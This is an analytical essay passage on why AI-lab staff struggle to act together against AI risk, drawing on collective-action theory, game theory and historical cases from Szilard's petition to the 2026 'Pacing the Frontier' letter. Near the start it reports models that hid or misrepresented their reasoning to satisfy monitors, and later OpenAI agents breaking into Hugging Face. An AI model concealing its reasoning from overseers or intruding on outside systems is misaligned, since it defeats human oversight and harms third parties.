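Two months later, staff seemed to be arguing about the danger quite openly inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The models had become hard to control in tests, and some hid or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy the people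 monitoring them.

The sources described disagreement about what to do. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

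Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority, unless he meant mainly senior researchers. The leaders of both companies have talked publicly about the danger, so it is unlikely that they carry on only because nobody has told them. The feeling that objecting would make no difference probably explains why some staff keep quiet now better than ignorance does, whether theirs or their bosses'.

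The report's sources were anonymous. An employee who read it learned that at least two dozen people thought the matter serious enough to discuss with a journalist, but not who they were or what they would be willing to do. Some who have spoken publicly are less certain than Coxon. Hours before he resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. Clark and Coxon are both worried, but they might vote differently on a proposal to stop a training run.

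It is even harder to know what colleagues would give up. In a post quoted by Slashdot, Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would gladly see his shares become worthless if that made survival 1% more likely. He expected a great many people across the industry would do the same. He may well be right about himself, but Tiede's participants were badly wrong when they made a similar guess about others. They expected 23% of people to donate, and 4% did.

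So not knowing how many others are worried probably explains little of the inaction since September 2026, but not knowing how many would act may still explain some of it. A lab's employees could find out by running an anonymous poll that asked each person whether they would refuse to work on a particular training run if most of their team did, and how many colleagues they thought would say yes. If 60% said yes and the average guess was 20%, showing everyone the result at the same meeting might lead some of them to refuse. If only 5% said yes, the result would probably discourage the few who had been ready to refuse.

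## Why agreement does not turn into joint action

Suppose the lab's staff run that poll, and at a meeting of all 1,000 employees, everyone learns that 600 of them fear what they are building and want to delay the next training run. That ends the pluralistic ignorance, but the run may still start on Monday, because each of the 600 now has to decide whether to act.

These technologists face a collective action problem, in which all would gain if enough of them acted, yet each has a reason not to. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, as many scholars had assumed they would. In a large group, each member enjoys the benefit whether or not she contributes, and her own contribution makes little difference. She therefore has a reason to leave the contributing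 to others, which economists call free riding.

Olson thought that large groups usually organise only when they can force people to contribute or can offer members something extra. American doctors, for example, got medical journals and help with malpractice suits by joining their association. Small groups manage better, especially if one member would gain so much that she would pay the whole cost herself.

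Safety from extinction is a benefit that nobody can withhold from free riders. Suppose that a walkout by 200 of the 1,000 employees would make the lab delay its run, and that each employee values the lower chance of dying at $100,000. Joining costs $50,000 in lost pay and prospects. If exactly 200 join, each of them ends up $50,000 better off, while each of the 800 who stay ends up $100,000 better off. An engineer who cares only about herself would join only if she thought there was more than a 50% chance that her joining would cause the delay.

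### The chance of being the 200th person

Her joining the walkout is decisive only if exactly 199 of her 999 colleagues join. If each of them joins independently with probability p, the chance of this is C(999, 199) × p¹⁹⁹ × (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰, where C(999, 199) is the number of ways to choose 199 people from 999.

| Chance that each colleague joins | Average number who join | Chance that she is decisive |
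|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 5 in a million |
| 20% | 200 | 3.2% |
| 25% | 250 | 23 in a million |

Even 3.2% is far below 50%, so a selfish engineer would not join in any of the three cases. An engineer who cares about strangers may join. If the delay would lower the chance of everyone's death by one in a million, it would save 8,000 expected lives. Her joining would then save about 250 expected lives if each colleague has a 20% chance of joining, but only 0.04 if each has a 15% chance. Suppose that she would lose her job by joining, and that staying in it would have saved 80 expected lives, as in the earlier replaceability example. She should join in the first case and stay in the second, though the only difference is how likely she thinks each colleague is to join.

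The formula exaggerates how sensitive the decision is to p, because nobody knows p that precisely. If she thinks all values between 10% and 30% are equally likely, her chance of being decisive is about 0.5%, and joining is worth about 40 expected lives. That is still less than 80, but a modest change in her other guesses would reverse the answer. The formula also assumes that managers ignore the first 199 resignations and give in at the 200th, which is unrealistic.

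### Waiting for others to go first

People can also wait to see what their colleagues do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before she joins.

In a hypothetical lab, 100 engineers are deciding whether to refuse to work on a training run. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must refuse first, and the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The engineer with a threshold of 0 refuses, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 1. Their two refusals bring in a third, and eventually all 100 refuse. A second lab is the same except that the engineer with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first engineer still refuses, but nobody is willing to be second, so she remains alone. A journalist might report a mutiny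 at the first lab and a single eccentric at the second, although the labs differ only in one engineer's threshold.

Granovetter found similar jumps with more realistic thresholds. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and about two-thirds of them lie between 13 and 37, about four of the 100 people act. If the middle two-thirds instead lie between 12 and 38, nearly everyone acts, because there are just enough people with low thresholds to set off the rest.

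After Coxon resigned, dozens of people publicly supported him, but far fewer gave up their jobs. The threshold model can explain this, since the same person might post a message once one other person has, but resign only once 300 others have. But some set of thresholds would fit almost any outcome, and nobody can observe a person's threshold until that person acts. Thresholds also change. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers probably raised some people's thresholds and may have lowered others'.

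It also matters who acts. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the most sought-after researchers has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A dozen such people might have more influence than 200 engineers, and Olson would expect them to organise more easily. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, though cancelling a donation costs a company much less than cancelling a training run. Staff also told Curi that they had pushed the company towards accepting regulation, but OpenAI said that what it saw in its own technology ultimately decided its policies.

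### Diffusion of responsibility

A person may also do nothing because many others could act, so it doesn't feel like her job. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this in 1968. Students in New York sat in separate rooms and talked about college life over an intercom. One speaker, whose part was a recording, mentioned that he had seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

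The students couldn't see one another, so calm faces can't have misled them. Darley and Latané concluded that each student felt less responsible when others could help, which they called diffusion of responsibility. When the experimenter came in, many of those who had done nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. They seemed, if anything, more upset than those who had gone for help.

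Later work has corrected the popular version of this research. Darley and Latané began it after newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and done nothing, but Rachel Manning and two colleagues found in 2007 that the evidence did not support that story. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled experiments with more than 7,000 participants and found that other bystanders made people less likely to help, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

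The footage and the 1968 experiment are compatible. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of helping, at least one will help about 84% of the time, close to the 85% for a lone listener. One helper is enough when someone has a seizure, and one employee may be enough to tell the head of safety about a fault, but a walkout needs hundreds of people. If sharing responsibility reduced participation in the same proportion as in the experiment, a walkout that 500 people would have joined had each felt fully responsible would draw only about 180.

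### A united lab still has rivals

Even if all 1,000 employees refuse and the lab stops, its competitors can carry on and may hire some of the people who refused. *Pacing the Frontier* raises this concern, saying that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. But the race may be closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts. Each hunter is tempted to run after a passing hare. Each would rather share the deer, but staying makes sense only if the others stay too.

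The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one lab in each game.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs pause | 3 | 4 |
| It races while its rival pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both labs race | 2 | 2 |
| It pauses while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that fully trusted its rival to pause would still race, because racing would give it 4 and pausing only 3. Promises are therefore useless without a penalty for breaking them. In the stag hunt, a lab prefers to pause if it is confident enough that its rival will. If q is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so the lab should pause if q is above two-thirds. Inspections could help a great deal in this game by raising that confidence, even if nobody could punish a cheat.

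Whether the labs face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what their leaders believe. A chief executive who expects to control the danger and make a fortune may prefer winning to any other outcome. One who thinks the first superintelligence will probably kill everyone, including its makers, gains nothing by being first. The fears that insiders describe therefore suggest a stag hunt, but two frightened labs can still end up racing if neither trusts the other, and a third lab that isn't frightened makes a race more likely. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can often punish cheating in a later round, but rivals may have no later chance to punish a lab that builds superintelligence first.

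Money also makes racing more attractive. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that American labs and officials fear losing the lead to China.

A company that pauses alone can resume later. OpenAI temporarily halted training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if no rival follows. If such a limited pause raised the worst payoff in the stag hunt from 0 to 1.5, pausing would be worthwhile with only a one-in-three chance that the rival followed. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which they seldom do.

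AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* recounts the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones reach advanced AI first. In 2026 Alexander objected to a strategy of stopping alone and raising awareness, arguing that if no global pause follows, the world will need safety-minded people at the leading labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause probably won't happen but thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm make one more likely. They disagree partly because nobody knows certain quantities, such as how much a public resignation raises the chance of a treaty.

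### Whether a few leaders could simply agree

Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, suggested that people exaggerate how hard it is to coordinate. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI could be enormously dangerous, yet they seem unable to stop racing to build it. Grace asked whether a pause would really not happen if the four talked and decided they wanted one. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one was on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. China's leader would also have to agree, but Grace asked what prevented anyone from talking to him.

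Olson's reasoning supports her, because a group of four people with enormous stakes should find it easiest to act. Some of them have also moved toward her position. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown that September.

But Amodei wrote on 30 November that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. A reliable agreement with China might remove the first reason, but the other two would remain even if every rival stopped. So at least one of Grace's four leaders doesn't want the agreement she thinks they could reach.

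Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants an immediate pause to show China that the US is serious, followed by negotiations, and a slow restart only if the negotiations fail.

It would also be hard to check that everyone keeps the agreement. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers, which gives governments something to control. Research into better training methods is much harder to monitor. As those methods improve, any chips outside the agreement can produce more powerful models, which weakens the agreement. Carlsmith also fears that restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage, though he still thinks the world should build the means to slow down. In the US, rivals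 who agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law unless the government approves.

### A pledge that binds only if others sign

Employees might agree to act even if their leaders won't. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge, a promise that binds only if a stated number of others make it too. Each signer would stop capability work for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed. The proposal leaves K and N open and suggests counting seven companies as frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

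A website would verify where each person worked and publish the number of signers at each lab without naming the labs. It would reveal signers' names only once every lab had N signers. The idea came partly from biologists who voluntarily stopped working towards "mirror life", organisms made of mirror-image molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

The pledge removes the danger of acting alone, and could overcome the gap in thresholds that stopped Granovetter's engineers. In the group where one engineer refused and nobody followed, the three lowest thresholds are 0, 2 and 2. Those three engineers could all sign a pledge that takes effect at three signatures, since two others would refuse with each of them. Their refusal would bring in the engineer with a threshold of 3, and then everyone else.

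Requiring signatures from every lab keeps signers from handing the lead to a rival, but it lets the least worried staff block joint action. If each of the seven labs had an independent 70% chance of reaching the signature threshold, the chance that all seven would reach it is only about 8%. Researchers in China who signed might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. Leaving out reluctant labs would make the condition easier to meet, but those labs could then catch up. One commenter estimated that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need at least xAI's staff to take part.

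Secrecy is difficult because the website has to verify that signers work at a lab, and the usual way to check is to send a message to a work address, which the employer controls. Even according to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to do this check. Encryption might hide the names from the organisers until enough people had signed, much as Callisto, a service for survivors of sexual assault, keeps a report sealed until someone else names the same attacker. But encryption alone wouldn't prove that a signer worked at a lab.

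Once the condition is met, employers learn the signers' names and can dismiss them. Those on work visas would also have to find a new sponsor quickly. A charity could promise to hire them, but it would need real work for perhaps hundreds of engineers at once. Some signers would probably break their promise, as most of the would-be donors in Tiede's experiment did, and others who expected this might break theirs too.

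A walkout will also achieve less if labs come to rely on computing power and AI systems more than on human researchers. In May, the proposal's author thought that labs still needed their researchers but that the time when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending. Since then, AI has taken over more of the work.

### Paying people to sign

The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract in 1998 to overcome free riding. Say ten people would each gain $100 from a project that costs $800. An organiser asks each to promise $80, which they pay only if all ten promise. If anyone refuses, nobody pays, and the organiser gives $5 to each person who promised.

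If anyone else refuses, a person earns $5 by signing and nothing by refusing. If everyone else signs, she gains $20 by signing and nothing by refusing, because her refusal stops the project. She does better by signing in both cases, so she doesn't have to guess what the others will do.

A donor could offer $500 to each engineer who signs a pledge to leave her lab, payable if fewer than 200 of the 1,000 sign. This would cost the donor at most $99,500. But engineers could still free ride, because one who expects 200 others to sign can stay out and enjoy the result. Tabarrok's example avoids this problem because its project needs all ten people.

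The payment also compensates people when the plan fails, but the loss engineers fear comes when it succeeds. Someone who doesn't share the worry and would lose $1 million in unvested shares by leaving would sign for the $500 only if she thought the plan had less than about a one in 2,000 chance of success. If nobody could enforce the promise to leave, she could sign anyway, collect the money if the plan failed and keep her job if it succeeded. The organisers would then not know how many of the 200 people who signed would actually leave.

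### Unions

A union offers workers a more familiar way to act together, with dues, elected representatives and sometimes a strike fund. The most advanced attempt to unionize a frontier lab is at Google DeepMind in London. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which resolves disputes between unions and employers, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports about 1,000 eligible staff. The company said it respected employees' right to choose and had acted in good faith, while a union official said management had treated earlier talks as box-ticking.

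*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the staff campaign grew largely out of concern about the Israeli military's use of the company's technology in Gaza, and that organisers want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. The company's legal position is that staff can negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts it takes. The staff's main advantage is that they are hard to replace, and the company is so worried about people leaving that it has had no layoffs in years.

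American law would limit a union in similar ways. Employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over what the business makes. The law doesn't protect supervisors, who could include some research leads, depending on their authority over others. A company can permanently replace workers who strike for better pay or conditions, although it must offer them suitable jobs that open up later. Engineers who struck to stop a training run might have even less protection, because they would be objecting to the product rather than to how the company treated them.

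Union members may also have different goals from the worried engineer. In *Unions for AI safety?*, an online discussion, one participant pointed out that workers often act over dangers to themselves but much less often over harms to outsiders, such as pollution. Companies might stop hiring people who seemed likely to slow them down. A participant in another discussion, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, doubted that workers would care about safety as much as their managers do. If Marks is right that senior employees are the most worried, a vote of the whole staff could favour going faster, particularly since many employees own shares.

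A strike normally ends when the employer grants enough of what the strikers want. A lab can raise pay or agree to two more weeks of testing, but it can't stop building advanced models without giving up most of its business. Strikers who demanded that it stop would in effect be resigning. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, they wanted their chief executive back, which the company could grant within days.

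DeepMind could meet the demand for a right to refuse particular projects and stay in business. Each engineer would still have to decide whether to use that right, and if only a few did, the company could give the work to others.

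## When technical workers acted together and what it achieved

Scientists and engineers have sometimes acted together despite these obstacles, with mixed results. The table compares seven attempts.

| Action | What people asked for | Cost of joining | Leaders' position | Visibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's petition, 1945 | No atomic attack unless Japan had rejected published surrender terms | Possible trouble with the army | Opposed | Secret | President Truman never saw it |
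| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | A worldwide delay to certain experiments | Months of lost work, for rivals too | Leading scientists proposed it | Published in major journals | The pause held, and safety rules followed |
| "Star Wars" pledge, 1985–86 | Refusal of missile-defence money | Lost funding, for those who wanted it | Government opposed | Public totals | The programme used other researchers |
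| Project Maven protest, 2018 | An end to a Pentagon contract and to all work on warfare | Some career risk | Opposed at first | Known throughout Google, then in the press | The contract lapsed, and a weapons ban lasted until 2025 |
| OpenAI letter, 2023 | The chief executive's return and a new board | Very low | Executives for, board against | List of names | He returned within five days |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Refusal of two military uses of AI | Some career risk | Divided | Public count, about half anonymous | OpenAI and Google made deals with the Pentagon |
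| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government help to build tools for pacing AI | Very low | Mostly in favour | Public list, about a quarter anonymous | Two companies endorsed it |

These cases are famous, so they are not a random sample. Suppose engineers have made 1,000 joint objections and 50 succeeded. If ten of the successes and ten of the failures became famous, half of the famous cases would be successes, even though only 5% of all the objections succeeded. Successes can also stay unknown, because a team that quietly persuades its manager to drop a project leaves little for historians to find.

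### Chicago, 1945

About six months after Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, scientists at its Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the United States would use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. They predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race and make other countries distrust the United States. They wanted the government to first demonstrate the bomb to foreign observers in an uninhabited place.

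Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, added a note pointing out that the report left out the lives a quick victory might save. Days later, four scientists on a panel, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

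Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard had toned down an earlier draft to attract more support, and he and 69 others in Chicago signed the final version.

He also sent copies to Los Alamos, where others were building the bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist there, later recalled that he took the petition to Oppenheimer, who told him scientists should not use their prestige to influence political decisions. Teller did not circulate it, so most of his colleagues never had the chance to sign it or find out who else would sign.

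Szilard sent the petition through official channels. General Groves held on to it until 1 August, when it reached Stimson's office. Truman was abroad and never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. The government kept the petition secret for years.

Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, had meanwhile polled 150 of its scientists on 12 July. They chose between five options:

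| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the US with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it in the war | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in the war | 2% |

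The poll can be read either as strong opposition to what happened or as majority support for an attack. 85% chose something other than immediate full use, but "a military demonstration in Japan" could have meant bombing a military base, or even a city with a base in it. Read that way, the top two rows add up to 61% support for an attack. A lab that polled its staff on "slowing down" without defining the term would have the same problem.

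The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak publicly. They formed associations, lobbied against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and helped win a 1946 law that put a civilian commission in charge. They didn't get the international control of nuclear weapons that many of them wanted.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria. Some feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. That July the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. The letter also urged caution with a third kind and proposed an international meeting.

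The pause lasted about seven months, and no violation of it is known. It ended in February 1975, when some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

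This is the clearest case of researchers voluntarily stopping work they thought might be catastrophic, but the conditions were unusually good. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most researchers depended on public funders who could enforce rules later. The people calling for the pause were leaders of the field and gave up their own experiments. Biologists also had little reason to fear that a rival would make a fortune during the seven months they waited. The organisers left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda, which made agreement easier but drew criticism afterwards.

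### Refusing "Star Wars" money

In 1983 President Reagan announced a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". Two years later physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began asking academics to pledge not to seek or accept money from the program. The physicists thought the shield would not work and would speed up the arms race. By May 1986 about 6,500 academics and graduate students had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's 20 top-ranked physics departments.

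Some signers gave up much more than others. An astronomer who would never have applied for the money lost nothing, while someone who built lasers might have turned down years of funding. The organisers' totals therefore counted the physicists who disliked the programme but did not measure how much research they had withheld from it.

The programme still had plenty of applicants and also used industry and government laboratories. Congress gave it less money than Reagan requested. The pledge may have contributed to doubts about the programme, but technical problems and better relations with the Soviet Union also did. The immediate result fit the replaceability argument fairly well. A boycott by most of the leading physicists did not stop the work, because the government could pay other people to do it.

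### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google employees learned that their company was working on Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. They wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. More than 4,000 people, roughly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, eventually signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned.

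That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the company also published AI principles, saying it would not develop technology designed to cause harm or enable surveillance that violated international norms. Within months, the protesters had won most of what they asked for, though the principles still allowed other military work.

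The concession cost Google little, since the Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, in a year when the company's revenue exceeded $130 billion. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google was also free to change the principles, because no contract with its staff required it to keep them. Google reversed its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.

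In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud-computing contract with Israel. A sit-in is more disruptive than a letter, so the two responses aren't directly comparable, but an engineer considering a protest in 2025 had more reason to fear being fired than one in 2018.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The president, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest, and several senior researchers followed. On Monday OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, said Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI team.

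The same day, employees published a letter threatening to quit and join them unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. About 500 of some 770 employees signed at first, and the number soon passed 700. By Tuesday night OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back with a mostly new board.

Within a few days and without a union, more than 90% of a frontier lab's staff had therefore threatened to leave. So a lack of time, individualism or poor organisation isn't what stops such people from acting together over catastrophic risk. But the conditions in 2023 differed in several ways from those of a safety walkout.

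Employees had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. An engineer who had expected to sell $1 million of shares could have lost most of that if the company fell apart. By contrast, joining a walkout over a training run would put her shares at risk.

Microsoft also removed most of the risk of unemployment for the signers. Their letter said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for them all. The threat to leave was believable because everyone could go together and continue much the same work. Nobody has offered to employ a whole lab's staff so that they can stop building advanced models.

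Most of the leaders who managed the staff day to day supported them, so an employee who signed the letter was agreeing with her own boss while defying a board she may never have met. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, signed it. So did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman and now said he regretted it.

Finally, colleagues could see who had signed. At first, a hesitant employee could see that she would not be alone. Once most of the company had signed, a missing name stood out. Some employees later told journalists that they had felt pressure to sign and didn't want to work for Microsoft. The final count may therefore overstate how many sincerely wanted Altman back. It may overstate even more how many would have resigned, which was never tested because the board gave way first.

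The staff could also easily tell whether their demand had been met, by checking whether Altman was chief executive again. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for the last two of those days, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Even so, the staff had overruled a board whose stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors. A later board that wanted to stop a profitable project for safety reasons would have to consider that the staff might overrule it too.

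### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI published the letter "We Will Not Be Divided". The letter, quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, demanded that the two companies "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to allow those uses.

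The letter's organisers seem to have understood the problem of common knowledge. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They verified signers' employment but let them stay anonymous. The number of signers passed 200 on the first Thursday, then 450, and eventually approached 1,000. Even the final number was a tiny share of the two workforces, since Google's parent alone had nearly 200,000 employees, though most of those employees don't build AI models.

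The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach to the deal "safety theater" and Sam Altman's public statements about it "straight up lies". Staff at OpenAI and Google, both competitors of Anthropic, then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government.

The campaign at Google went on for months. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported in April that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed another letter. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, used his own time to write limits for government contracts, had lunch with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and messaged the chief executive. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, but that Google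 then quietly signed a deal and nobody evaluated his proposal.

Employees at both companies could see that they agreed with one another, but this was not enough because executives made the decisions. A Google executive who wanted to refuse could see only that OpenAI had made a deal, which made refusing look like a bigger sacrifice. The signers had also not said what they would do if the companies ignored them.

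### What 1,324 people asked for in July

The largest joint statement by frontier-lab staff so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, that helped to organise the statement.

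There were 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, and 1,324 by the time of Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, five days later. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided early counts by the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced the result:

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
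|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn counts some people who have left their companies and misses employees who never joined the site. The total of 10,219 is far too small to include all of Google, yet the signers include someone from Google's cloud business. The staff counts also include salespeople and recruiters. A few of them signed, but the share among researchers was probably higher. Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed.

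Low percentages are normal for petitions. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) described a campaign two weeks earlier on an issue that affects workers directly. Its 4,500 signatures were about 2% of the workforce of Google's parent company. Employees might not sign because they disagree, never saw the petition or dislike petitions, so some of the 96% who didn't sign in July were worried too.

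The signers also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now "kind of" wished they were harder.

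Such different people could sign because the wording was mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, accused the letter of "softpedaling". He said that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, nobody would start by praising how it might improve commutes. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger wording but thought the compromise was close to the best available, since a franker letter would have lost signatures. Szilard had faced the same choice between franker wording and more signatures with his first draft.

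### What it means when the boss signs

Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders signed the July letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. This could be a sign of the staff's power, or of how little the companies would have to do to meet the letter's requests.

The letter arguably asked for very little. No lab had to delay a model or give up any money, and the government would do most of the work of building the tools. A company might also welcome rules that bind its rivals, or the reputation for caution that comes from asking for them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". Amodei signed in July and wrote in November that pausing was undesirable, which was consistent because the letter committed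 him only to wanting the option.

A leader's signature also makes the other signatures harder to interpret. An Anthropic engineer who signed after Amodei was publicly agreeing with her chief executive, which carries little risk and might help her career. Her signature is weak evidence that she would refuse to work on a training run he had approved. Even so, about a quarter of the first day's signers were anonymous, including some at Anthropic, compared with about half in the early days of the February letter. This difference is consistent with the idea that support from above makes people less afraid, though the February signers may also have been more afraid because they were opposing the Pentagon.

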